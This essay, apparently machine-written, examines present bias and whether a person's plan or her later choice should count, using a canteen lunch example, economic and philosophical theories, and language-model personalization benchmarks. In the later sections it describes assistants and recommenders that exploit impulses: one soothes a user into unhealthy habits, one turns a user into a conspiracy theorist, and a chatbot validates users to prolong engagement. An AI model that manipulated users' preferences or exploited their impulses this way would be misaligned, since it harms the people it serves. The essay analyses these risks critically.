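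They also prove that an assistant can detect confirmation bias by making the person's favored option fail several times in a row. A user who explains away bad results will keep choosing it after an unbiased user would have given it up. Their proof doesn't cover present bias, and an assistant that deliberately gave people bad lunches to study them would be unpleasant to use. Asking the woman about a different date changes the situation more gently.

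Commitments provide similar evidence. If the canteen refuses to sell Beth chips on Fridays, she gains if they are a treat that she regrets but loses if they are a medicine. Her detour is also a kind of commitment, which an observer can see without asking her. But a learner has to allow for noise in these choices too, as the gym members' contracts showed.

People can also say what they want. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a student who keeps asking a chatbot for direct answers. A system that learns from those requests will supply more answers, although hints would serve her better if she wants to learn the subject. Telling the chatbot about that goal would help, provided she means it and isn't just saying what a good student is supposed to say.

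### Language models and outdated preferences

Many assistants now rely on large language models, which draw on earlier conversations with a user and usually have no explicit reward function for her. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models notice when a person's preferences have changed. They created 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations. A life event sometimes changes a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without saying what she now prefers. In one example, a woman who likes philosophical discussions in the form of questions becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct advice. The model must choose among five replies to a later message. When the user's preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits her old preference.

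The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8 percent of the time. Ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing, which is possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five other test runs, without the conversation history, had all answered incorrectly. When the 25 models were wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 25 percent if errors were spread evenly. Their accuracy was also 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. Every model showed both effects, but they are small, so most errors must have other causes.

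Newer models still had difficulty. On a sample of 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5 percent and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5 percent. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't improve their scores. Adding to those conversations one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points, respectively. So the models mainly had difficulty inferring the new preference from the event, and a plain statement removed part of that difficulty.

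To make the simulated changes realistic, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Before a planned event, people rated six preferences that it might affect, and they rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5 percent of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. It is therefore fairly common for people's stated preferences to change considerably within two weeks. But two ratings can't show whether a change will last, and some of these changes may have been passing moods.

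HorizonBench doesn't test whether a model can tell a lapse from a changed preference. A simulated user's preferences stay fixed until a life event changes them, and the program writes every conversation to fit the user's current preferences. No simulated user plans to eat a salad, eats chips instead and still wants salad the next week. A model could therefore treat every departure from an old preference as a new preference without lowering its score.

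The benchmark in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) separates preferences that still hold, preferences that have become uncertain because the context has shifted, and preferences that the user has explicitly revised. Dey, Das and colleagues find that models rely too much on existing preferences in all three cases. The benchmark has no separate category for lapses, though a lapse might make a preference look uncertain.

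*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It builds simulated users from more than a million anonymized social media actions and separates lasting preferences from short-term interests, such as an interest in hotels that ends with the trip. It treats an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated one as a possible sign of a real shift. A single portion of chips would therefore leave the woman's profile unchanged, which seems right. But present bias produces the same contradiction week after week. An explicit action such as a "like" scores one point, and a lasting preference needs 20 points when the evidence is explicit. If each request for chips counted as an explicit action, 20 Fridays would be enough to establish a lasting preference for them, although her Monday orders would count against it.

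One of their tests also rewards a system for predicting impulses. The system has to rank 16 posts, and the correct answer is the one the user responded to shortly afterwards. Even if she had resolved to stop looking at such posts, the system would score best by ranking that post first.

A test that separated lapses from changed preferences would need pairs of simulated users with the same record of Monday orders and Friday lunches. One user in each pair would have fixed values and a present bias, and the other would have come to like chips for good. The conversations would have to contain some further clue, such as what each user said on Friday about the following week. The system would then have to order next Friday's lunch, and the right order would be salad for the biased user and chips for the other. Salad is right for the biased user only if her plan should count over her choice on the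 day.

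## Deciding whether the plan or the later choice should count

Suppose an observer knows for certain that the woman at the canteen has a β of 0.7, that she had her usual breakfast on Friday, and that her tastes haven't changed. The observer then knows exactly why she went back on her order. The chips were worth −1.4 to her on Monday and 0.4 on Friday. Both figures correctly describe what she wanted at the time, so someone still has to decide whether to serve her the meal she ordered or the chips.

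A person's choices can show that she gives extra weight to the present, but not that she is wrong to do so. Calling her "biased" implies that she is wrong, and so seems to settle the question in favor of the plan. Ericson and Laibson introduced a more neutral term, "present-focused preferences", for a wide class of models that includes present bias.

Any answer can be tested on three versions of her story. In the *lapse*, she goes back on her plan only because of present bias, with a β of 0.7. In the *conversion*, she has no present bias, but a friend's sudden death that week convinces her that she has been too careful, and from then on she counts the damage from chips as 4 instead of 8. In the *drift*, she signed a standing order for salad when she counted the damage as 8, and that figure has since fallen by half a unit a year without her ever thinking about it.

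### Judging her by the long run

Economists most often answer by asking what she would choose if β were 1. The chips would then come to −2, so she should have the salad. O'Donoghue and Rabin did this in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) by imagining a date before the story begins, when the person has nothing to decide and weighs all later dates equally.

One argument for counting the plan is that the extra weight she gives to Friday depends on when she is choosing, not on the lunch. She gives it on Friday and withdraws it on Saturday, when only the damage is left and she presumably wishes she'd had the salad. People also seem to favor the plan when they think about their own lives. Thaler and Sunstein (2008) ask in *Nudge* how many people make a New Year's resolution to smoke more, implying that few do.

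Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, discuss a woman who plans to have salad and then wants pizza. They point out that the same formula also allows her plan to be the mistake. People may be happiest when they live in the moment, and may plan badly because they think about pleasure too abstractly. None of the woman's choices could refute this reading. They also raise the possibility of "type-A paternalism", in which hard-working economists impose their own values on everyone else, and note that people on their deathbeds rarely regret having spent too little time at the office.

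The number of days on which she favors the salad doesn't help decide whether the plan should count. She favors it from Monday to Thursday for the same reason, that she can't have the pleasure yet, so the four days are one opinion repeated. New Year's resolutions have the same weakness, because people make them in advance. Public support for healthy-living policies is also doubtful evidence. *Better off, as judged by themselves* cites a systematic review in which such policies were most popular with people who didn't engage in the targeted behavior.

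If someone asked her which of her two choices should count, she would have to answer before either choice takes effect, just as she placed Monday's order in advance. Bernheim and Taubinsky conclude that relying on her answer assumes what it was supposed to prove, that judgments made in advance are the sound ones.

The long-run view therefore needs a premise about what is good for her that doesn't come from her choices. One respectable premise is that each day of her life matters equally. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* goes further in letting welfare override choice. It recommends deferring to people's choices by default, but allows exceptions if, for example, those choices shorten their lives and give them too little in return. That would justify a good deal of interference with smokers, but would hardly justify interfering with someone eating one portion of chips.

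### Respecting the choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without a premise about which choice should count. They rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, whenever she chooses and however the options are presented. They prove that this ranking has no cycles, and that no other ranking that always respects her choices ranks more pairs of options.

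If her β were 0.8, she would choose the salad on both days, and the salad would be better for her. With a β of 0.7, her choices conflict, so the criterion doesn't determine which option is better for her.

Adding money to the options shows how large the undecided region is. Suppose again that a dollar paid in a year is worth one unit to her. On Monday she would choose chips over salad only if the chips came with more than $2. On Friday she would choose salad over chips only if the salad came with more than $0.57, because 0.7 × 0.57 is about 0.4. So chips with $3 are better for her than salad alone, and salad with $1 is better than chips alone, because she would make those choices on both days. If the chips come with less than $2, or the salad with less than $0.57, her choices on the two days conflict and there is no answer about which option is better for her.

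Bernheim and Rangel let an observer narrow this region by excluding choices that rest on a misunderstanding. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only left before stepping into the street, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This choice is not evidence that they want to be hit by a car. Bernheim and Taubinsky set two conditions for calling a choice a mistake. The person must choose differently in some other situation, and she must have misperceived her options or their consequences in this one, despite having the information to perceive them correctly.

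In the canteen example, this rule can exclude either choice. If the smell of frying makes her forget what chips do to her, the observer drops Friday's request and concludes that the salad is better. If she ordered straight after a meal and underestimated how hungry she would be, the observer drops Monday's order and concludes that the chips are better. Bernheim and Rangel would also drop the choices an addict makes when reminders of the drug are present, because brain research suggests that such reminders make him overestimate the reward.

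But the woman with plain present bias understands what she is choosing, including the harm the chips will do. Bernheim and Taubinsky find little general evidence, outside research on addiction, that people misperceive their options when they choose in the moment. Saying that she fails to carry out her own judgment on Friday assumes that she still has Monday's aim then, but she may have a different aim whenever the food is in front of her.

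Bernheim and Rangel also consider counting only choices that settle a whole plan at once. For someone spreading a fixed sum over a lifetime, the best plan is then the one she prefers at the first date. Suppose that on Monday she wants salad for Friday, but on Friday she wants chips. On Monday she is offered a biscuit that day with salad on Friday, or no biscuit with chips on Friday, and she picks the salad package. She can choose between these packages only on Monday, because by Friday the biscuit is in the past. Nothing she wants on Friday can contradict Monday's choice, so the salad package counts as better. It would still count as better if the biscuit came with the chips instead, provided she cared about the biscuit only a little. Without the biscuit, she could choose again on Friday, and because her two choices would conflict, neither meal would count as better.

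Her preference about the biscuit on Monday prevails only because nobody can make choices about the past, which is no reason to think that she judges better on Mondays.

The criterion leaves open what her choices can't settle, and it is useful to a government that can wait for evidence or choose some other policy. It is less useful to whoever is serving the lunch, because serving nothing is also a decision, and she would reject it on both days.

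### Doubts about a consistent inner person

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that the search for a person's real preference rests on a bad picture of the mind. They say that economists who correct people's choices imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a shell of human psychology, and assume that removing the shell would reveal a consistent preference.

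Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who chooses whichever of cream cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. They then give him the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi. Joe now knows everything about how the cake tastes and how the fruit affects his health, but these facts may still not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he can keep taking whatever is at the front without breaking any rule of reasoning.

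Even with perfect self-control, the woman, like Joe, would still have to decide what to eat. Self-control would only enable her to act on her decision. Her case differs from Joe's because she has a definite opinion on Mondays about what she ought to eat on Fridays, while Joe has no opinion about where the cake should stand. Infante and colleagues themselves allow that a model with two conflicting systems may reasonably describe drug users who repeatedly try to quit and fail.

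*The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that one can correct preferences without believing in an inner agent. Consistency can be a standard that a person's attitudes ought to meet, whether or not anything inside her already meets it. This answers the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't determine which lunch to favour, because a woman who always prefers chips is as consistent as one who always prefers salad.

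Sugden would rather not ask what she really prefers. By his *opportunity criterion*, having more options is in a person's interest, whether or not her choices are consistent. The canteen should therefore sell both dishes and give her the one she asks for. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden defends giving opportunity priority over welfare, and over particular parts of welfare such as health.

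*Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) objects that this standard assumes people respond to uncertainty about their future preferences by rejecting every kind of self-constraint. Many people don't, including the bank customers in the Philippines who locked up their own savings. It is also unclear what the standard recommends for them. If the canteen offers on Monday to refuse to sell her chips on Friday, she has one more option on Monday and, if she accepts, one fewer on Friday.

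Sugden accepts that self-control can fail. According to Lever (2021), Sugden's test is whether the person recognizes two conflicting desires in the heat of the moment, one of which she would endorse in circumstances that an observer can specify independently. Few choices of an unhealthy lunch would meet this test. Thaler and Sunstein say that their policies make people better off "as judged by themselves", but Sugden (2016) argues that this is true in a meaningful sense in far fewer cases than they have in mind. Lever thinks Sugden's test fits badly with the rest of his theory and is really the philosopher Frankfurt's idea.

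### Desires about desires, resolutions and later selves

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. He describes an unwilling addict who craves a drug but also wants to give it up, and who wants to act on the desire to give it up rather than on the craving. When this addict takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt sees him as moved by a force that isn't his own will. A willing addict has the same craving but is glad to have it.

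On this view, we should ask the woman on Friday whether she wishes she didn't want the chips. This is better than asking her on Monday which day should count, because on Friday she answers while she is tempted. If she says yes with the chips already on her tray, her judgment about which desire she should act on is the same on both days.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a desire about a desire is just one more desire. A person who disapproves of her own desire for chips may have picked up that disapproval from a magazine, and it is hard to see why it should count for more than her appetite. Sebo (2014), in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, argues that giving in need not be irrational, because a person can rationally do what is best from the standpoint of "part of me" even while thinking that something else would be best for her as a whole.

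Frankfurt's addict knows throughout which of his desires he endorses. So does the Ulysses in *Self-control and Akrasia*, who isn't tied to the mast and freely jumps into the sea against his better judgment. Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), thinks that temptation more often works by changing a person's judgment about what is best. By the time someone who planned to order salad reaches the counter, she no longer believes that the salad is best. She believes that one portion of chips can't matter, and if asked which choice she endorses, she will say the chips.

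Holton argues that people make resolutions to hold out against shifts like this one. He defines weakness of will as being too ready to revise a resolution, and he thinks willpower consists largely in not reconsidering. This account fits a woman who resolved on Monday to eat better, but not one who only ticked a box on a form. Refusing to reconsider also preserves foolish resolutions. Holton accepts that some developments justify thinking again, but the woman has to recognize them at the counter, where her judgment is least reliable.

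A resolution that lasts for decades raises a different problem. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to consent. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel unable to agree, because only the young man could release her from the promise, and he is no longer there.

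The argument assumes that the ties between a person's earlier and later selves can weaken gradually, as memories, aims and character change. Between Monday and Friday they hardly weaken at all, so the woman at the canteen can't claim that a different person ordered the salad. Over thirty years the argument may also prove too much, because if the middle-aged man is almost a different person, then the land the young man planned to give away was almost someone else's.

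Pettigrew (2019), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a compromise in which a person whose values change should choose by a weighted average of her past, present and future values. If we apply this to the lapse by averaging Monday's −1.4 and Friday's 0.4, the average favors the chips only if Friday's value gets more than about 78 percent of the weight. We could just as well leave β out of Monday's figure, since it never affects what she chooses on Mondays. Monday's figure is then −2, and the threshold rises to about 83 percent. The answer depends on the weights and on how we put the values of different days on the same scale, and we can't infer either from her choices.

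The table applies each view to the lapse, the conversion and the drift.

| View | Lapse | Conversion | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long run (β = 1) | Salad | Chips, if her new values count | Chips, if her present values count |
| Choices that never conflict | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Freedom at each moment | Chips | Chips | Chips |
| Desires about desires | Salad, if on Friday she wishes she didn't want chips | Chips, if she is glad of the change | No answer until she thinks about it |
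| Resolutions | Salad, if she had resolved on it | Chips, if her friend's death is a good reason to think again | Salad until something makes her think again |
| Ties to an earlier self | No separate self to keep faith with | Chips, unless someone promised to hold her to salad | The old order loses its claim by degrees |
| Averaging over selves | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights | Chips, but later than by her present tastes alone |

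Setting β, the present-bias parameter, to 1 doesn't settle whether the plan or the later choice should count for a convert, whose values have changed but who has no present bias. Once a helper knows what she values, he can use this long-run view to weigh her well-being on different days, but he still has to choose between her old and new values. Most economists who use this view assume that values stay fixed.

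Bernheim and Rangel's criterion does not settle the conversion case because the woman's old order and her new choice conflict, and neither rests on a misunderstanding. This is hard to accept. She has thought about her life and changed her mind, so her new choice of lunch should count even though it conflicts with her earlier order.

The drift is a problem for anyone who looks for a moment of decision. Judged only by her current tastes, chips become the better lunch in the fifth year, when the damage has fallen to 5.5. If she gives equal weight to her values in every year so far, the average damage doesn't fall below 6 until the ninth year. Including her future values would make that date earlier. For several years, the better lunch therefore depends on how much respect she owes her past values, which she no longer holds but never consciously gave up.

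### What speaks for the later choice

The plan may be a worse guide than the later choice, which is easy to forget because most of these views were designed with lapses in mind. When she decides on Monday to give up Friday's chips, she doesn't yet feel what it is like to go without them, as she will on Friday.

The same arrangement looks much less wise when it is applied to pain. In *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values* (1984), Christensen-Szalanski asked women about anesthesia a month before they gave birth, during labor and a month afterward. They tended to want to avoid it beforehand, shifted toward wanting it during active labor, and shifted back by a month after the birth. This is the pattern of a lapse, since the judgments before and after agree with each other and conflict with the one made during labor. Yet few people would conclude that a midwife should refuse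 pain relief to a woman in labor who asks for it. The woman knows something about the pain that she didn't know when she made the plan and may not fully recall a month later.

Plans can also be too austere by the planner's own standards. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, Kivetz and Keinan (2006) found that people's regret about choosing virtue over pleasure, such as work over a party, grows with time. Guilt about indulgence fades, while the sense of having missed out on life's pleasures gets stronger. In *Remedying Hyperopia* (2008), they found that people who first judged how much they would regret their choice in the distant future were more likely to choose an indulgence than people who judged how they would feel soon afterward. The effect also appeared in real purchases.

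These findings pose a problem for the long-run view because people who take a very long view sometimes favor having the treat. If the woman at the canteen rates the chips at 6 on Mondays but would actually get 8.5 units from them, they are worth having even with β set to 1.

Hindsight has its own distortions, however. Someone who skipped a party to study may still regret missing it, while taking for granted the degree she owes to that evening. A single party is also a poor model for a weekly habit, such as eating chips every Friday. The harm from the chips adds up over forty years, and a person who looks back fondly on one indulgence may not feel the same about two thousand.

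The later choice has the strongest claim to count when the person learns something by being in the situation, as in labor, or when the plan forbids pleasures that she will go on missing. The claim is weaker when she chooses a thirtieth portion of chips, because she can hardly learn anything about chips from it that she didn't know on Monday.

### Signs that she has really changed

Under several of these views, the answer depends on whether the person has lapsed or has genuinely changed their preferences, so a helper who follows one of those views has to know which has happened. The usual signs of a genuine change are useful, but any of them can mislead.

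A change in values should outlast the temptation. A woman who planned to eat salad but chose fried food will want salad again once the temptation has gone, if she only lapsed. But a desire can also last without the person ever coming to value it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, for example, may crave the drug for twenty years and wish every day that he didn't.

If her values have changed, the change should also show in her choices about distant dates, such as next Friday's lunch. But resignation can lead to the same choices. If she has ordered salad in advance and then eaten chips every week for a year, she may start ordering chips only because she knows she will eat them anyway and doesn't want to waste a salad.

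Another test is whether the new preference survives calm reflection, away from the temptation. But this test can give the wrong answer, as it does for Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn. Huck was raised to believe that helping a slave escape is theft. After thinking hard about how he has helped his friend Jim escape, he concludes that he ought to turn Jim in, but he can't do it. His loyalty to Jim shows what he has come to care about, even though his considered judgment still follows the morality he grew up with.

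People who have changed can usually give reasons, as the convert can when she talks about her friend. But people can also easily find reasons for doing what they want. A smoker who has just abandoned an attempt to quit will mention a grandfather who smoked until he was ninety. And some real changes come without reasons and don't need them. For example, a man who has stopped liking coffee can't explain why.

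The signs fail in different ways, so each can be used to catch errors in the others. If asked, the resigned woman and the addict would both say they wish they wanted something else. The smoker's interest in his grandfather may not outlast the craving. What Huck goes on doing is a better guide than what he says he thinks. Checking more than one sign takes time, often weeks, and a helper who has to act on Friday will usually have seen only one or two.

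Even certainty that a person's preferences have changed would not always be enough to decide whether the plan or the later choice should count. Suppose Parfit's nobleman has held his new opinions for years, applies them to what his children will inherit, stands by them when he thinks them over, and can explain them well. His wife then has no doubt that he has changed, but she still has to decide whether to keep her promise.

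## How reading impulses as new preferences licenses exploitation

An assistant that has to place an order by noon could avoid these difficulties by giving people whatever they want at the moment. If the woman at the canteen asks for chips on Friday, then she now prefers chips, and Monday's order is out of date. The policy sounds modest, because nobody has to decide what is good for her. It becomes dangerous when the assistant can also choose when to ask her:

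1. The assistant tries to satisfy the preferences a person has at the time.
2. It counts every impulse as such a preference.
3. It can choose when and how to make an offer.
4. It therefore does best by making offers at the moments when she is most likely to give in.
5. Its own records count every accepted offer as a benefit to her.

Step 1 is reasonable. An assistant that ignored current preferences would keep ordering salad for someone who had thought about her life and changed her mind.

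The mistake is in step 2. A program can make it without anyone intending it to, for example if a learning algorithm treats each Friday's choice of chips as a new preference.

Step 3 doesn't require any cunning either. Suppose the assistant can offer Friday's chips on Monday or at noon on Friday. With the same noise in her choices as before, she accepts about 20 percent of the Monday offers and 60 percent of the Friday ones. Any program that tries both times and keeps the one she accepts more often will settle on Friday at noon, even if it has no concept of weakness.

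### A hundred offers at noon

Suppose the assistant makes a hundred offers at moments when the chips are worth 0.4 to her, and she accepts them all. By Friday's values, she has gained 100 × 0.4 = 40 units. By Monday's values, each portion left her 2 units worse off, so she has lost 200. (With her β of 0.7 included, the loss is 140.)

Now suppose the assistant makes the same offers to the woman who has no present bias but sometimes misses breakfast, and makes them only on days when she has missed it. Each portion is again worth 0.4 to her, so a hundred are worth 40, and they are worth the same by her values on Monday. An assistant that has learned when to make these offers serves her well.

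Both women leave the same record of a hundred offers, a hundred acceptances and a gain of 40. So step 4 describes exploitation only if it is a mistake to read the impulses as new preferences, and no one could detect that mistake from the record that step 5 refers to.

### Selling the lock and then the key

Someone might still side with Friday's values and say the first woman got what she wanted. That defense fails if a seller makes money from both days.

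On Monday, the woman expects to give in on Friday if the canteen has chips, so having them locked away is worth up to 1.4 to her. The seller charges 1 for the lock. On Friday, the chips are worth up to 0.4 to her, and the seller charges 0.3 to unlock them. Both prices are in units of pleasure she gives up on the day she pays, for example by going without coffee. By her own reckoning, she gains 0.4 on Monday and 0.1 on Friday, so a system that adds up these gains records a benefit of 0.5.

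But she has paid 1.3 units and eaten the chips, which she would have eaten anyway without the seller. If this happens every week, she loses 67.6 units in a year. On both Monday and Friday, she would rather have the chips without paying for a lock and a key. So we can say that the seller has harmed her without deciding which day's values should count.

Economists call such a series of trades a *money pump* or a *Dutch book*. In *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing*, Ainslie describes the general form, in which a competitor repeatedly buys something from a person when she undervalues it and sells it back when she wants it more.

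The lock and key only work on someone who is partly naive. A sophisticated woman won't pay for the lock because she foresees that she would pay for the key. A completely naive woman won't buy the lock either, because she is sure that she will eat the salad without it. But suppose a woman's β is 0.7 and she believes it will be 0.73. She expects the chips to be worth 6 − 0.73 × 8 = 0.16 on Friday, so she thinks she would eat them if they were there but wouldn't pay 0.3 for a key. She therefore buys the lock, and on Friday she wants the key after all.

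With a small change, the seller can exploit the completely naive woman too. He makes chips her standing order, charges her 1 on Monday to change it to salad, and charges her 0.3 on Friday to change it back.

### Why a rule against changing people can miss this

An obvious safeguard would be to forbid a system from changing what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study why a system might try to do this. In their main example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse if she later asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

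In a second version of the story, the assistant's training rewards it for Alice's future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although the outcome might have horrified her at the start.

One objective that can lead to such results is what Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward*. It judges each step by the reward function the person has at that step:

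total = R₀(step 0) + R₁(step 1) + R₂(step 2) + …

Here R₀ is the person's reward function at the start, R₁ is the one a step later, and so on. A video recommender that learns from clicks in effect uses this objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of Bob, a man who hates conspiracy theories. The system scores −100 for showing him the first one, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates every later one at +100. The system's total score is therefore positive from the third one on.

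Alice and Bob both come to want different things, but the woman at the canteen may have the same tastes and the same β after a hundred portions of chips as she had before. Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences someone's reward function if the function develops differently than it would have had the system done nothing. They consider a rule that maximizes real-time reward without such influence, and object that it may be too cautious because it permits only inaction in most of their examples. At the canteen, the rule isn't cautious enough, because the woman's craving comes at noon on Fridays whether or not the assistant exists. An assistant that waits for the craving has therefore not influenced her reward function.

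The rule would still forbid some versions of the trick. Carroll and colleagues count emotions as part of the state of mind that determines a person's evaluations. A canteen that blew the smell of frying into her office would change that state and so break the rule. If the rule protected only her lasting values, it would permit the smell too.

If the assistant recorded her pleasure on Friday and the damage on Saturday as each occurred, it would get 6 − 8 = −2 per portion and would stop selling her chips. Real-time reward alone therefore doesn't lead it to sell them. But most systems use a person's choices as a substitute for those figures. She makes a choice on Friday but not on Saturday, so these systems never count the damage.

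Planning further ahead solves this only in some cases. Carroll and colleagues discuss clickbait, which attracts users at first but later makes them distrust the recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead will use clickbait, while one that plans further ahead will avoid it because distrustful users click less. But if the woman regrets her chips every Saturday and still accepts them every Friday, a system that counts acceptances won't detect the regret however far ahead it plans.

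### A platform that wants its users to be happy

This exploitation doesn't require greed, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. In their example, a guest at a party has eaten nearly a whole bowl of chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping the host will move it somewhere else.

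Their model applies this to someone looking through a stream of posts or videos. Her impulsive *system 1* reacts to each item, and her *system 2* thinks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat what system 2 wants as her actual preference, which is a choice about whose view should count. The model has four parameters:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while she is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what she could be doing instead.
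- *q*, the *span*, is the probability after each item that system 2 is still interested.
- *p*, the *moreishness*, is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that she moves on to the next one without deciding to.

A visit has two phases. During the first, she gains v − W per item, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. Then system 2 has had enough, but she can leave only when an item fails to hook system 1. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. Altogether,

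net value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, system 2 keeps her away from the platform. The table shows some results for v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
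| As moreish as she will put up with | 0.80 | 0.91 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

In the second and third rows, visits grow from 5 items to 9, but one change nearly doubles what she gets out of a visit and the other cuts it by 40 percent. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell these changes apart. If its managers believe that longer visits mean happier users, they will welcome both.

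Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can vary only how moreish its content is, the level that produces the longest visits leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. If the content were any more moreish, she would quit. This may be why some people delete their accounts while they are among the heaviest users.

Moreishness can also come with real enjoyment. Suppose the value of an item rises from 3 to 3 + p as the content becomes more moreish. The user then does best when p is about 0.55, where she gets 11.5 instead of 10. Her visits are longest when p is about 0.94, where she again gets nothing. A platform that removed everything moreish would therefore also make a mistake, though a smaller one.

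In this model, the user never does worse on average than if she stayed away, because she knows how hard it will be to stop. A naive user can do worse because she underestimates how hard it will be. If p is 0.95 and she thinks it is 0.8, she expects a visit to be worth 6 but gets 10 − 19 = −9 on average.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms ask users how long they wanted to stay and compare the answers with how long they stayed. Platforms can also check whether users report being happier after long visits. They have far fewer survey answers than clicks, but a few may be enough to show which kind of content they have.

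Users might also try to teach the algorithm what they want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, studies what this requires when the algorithm maximizes engagement. In the model, a user's system 2 decides whether to open an item, and her system 1 decides how long to stay. If a tempting item holds her for ten minutes and a more rewarding one for four, she has to open the tempting one less than 40 percent of the time for the algorithm to get more engagement by offering the other. Each time she skips the tempting item, she gives up some enjoyment now and benefits only later. Shirali proves that users who look far enough ahead can steer the algorithm, while the others are steered toward whatever maximizes engagement.

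That is a problem for present-biased people, who give the future the least weight even though they have the most reason to steer the system. Shirali gives the example of a therapy chatbot that keeps conversations going by validating the user's feelings, even if this delays progress. Shirali also finds that a small, mildly annoying signal, such as an extra click that means "I don't want this", greatly reduces how far ahead users need to look. These results are theoretical and don't show how often real chatbots behave this way.

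### Contracts that profit from optimism

Companies were profiting from people's mistakes about their own future behavior long before they had recommendation systems. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) examined the contracts and daily attendance of 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went about 4.3 times a month, so each visit cost them more than $17, when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. Over their membership, they paid the club about $1,400 on average, about $600 more than they would have paid using passes.

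A sophisticated member might choose the flat fee to encourage herself to go, since each visit is then free. But members predicted 9.5 visits a month and made 4.17, and a sophisticated member would have predicted her visits more accurately. Members also let more than two full months pass between their last visit and canceling. DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence explains the findings best. Members may have overestimated their self-control or how efficiently they would get things done. Pressure from sales staff could explain most of the other findings, but not the wrong predictions.

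A gym profits from people's plans rather than their impulses. It signs them up when they intend to exercise and collects the fee while they stay at home. So a company can exploit someone by treating her resolution as a reliable forecast, just as it can by treating her craving as a settled preference. A company that sells her a lock to hold her to her plan, then sells her the key when she wants to abandon it, exploits her in both ways.

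Lenders can do something similar. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control*, model a market in which lenders compete for present-biased borrowers. The loans look cheap if the borrower repays quickly, but carry a large penalty for falling behind. Naive borrowers expect to repay quickly, but they fall behind and pay the penalty.

Suppose repaying on time is as unpleasant as losing 75 units, and repaying a month late is as unpleasant as losing 100. When the payment is due, a borrower will multiply the later loss by a β of 0.7, but she believes her β will be 0.76. She therefore expects to weigh 75 now against 76 later and pay on time. When the day comes, she weighs 75 against 70 and puts it off. Because she overestimated her β by 0.06, she loses 25 units more than if she had paid on time.

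A smaller mistake wouldn't necessarily help her. If she believed her β would be 0.71, the lender could set the cost of paying on time at 70.5. She would still expect to pay on time but then put it off, and would lose 29.5. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, even borrowers who overestimate their β only slightly are much worse off than those who know it exactly. They also borrow too much, because they underestimate what the loan will cost. Under reasonable conditions, lenders don't need to know who is naive, because borrowers sort themselves by the contracts they choose and the repayments they make.

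Heidhues and Kőszegi conclude that a ban on large penalties for putting off small repayments can make borrowers better off. They judge whether a borrower is better off by her preferences when she takes out the loan. American rules on mortgages in 2008 and credit cards in 2009 restricted some of these penalties.

But a penalty in a contract doesn't prove that the lender is exploiting anyone. Chatterjee and Garrett derive similar contracts for consistent borrowers whose patience varies at random. These borrowers also get worse terms when they turn out to be impatient and spend early. Heidhues and Kőszegi had argued that models with consistent borrowers would lead to roughly the opposite kind of contract, so this result weakens one of their reasons for thinking that real loans reflect borrowers' naivety.

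### An experiment with phone limits

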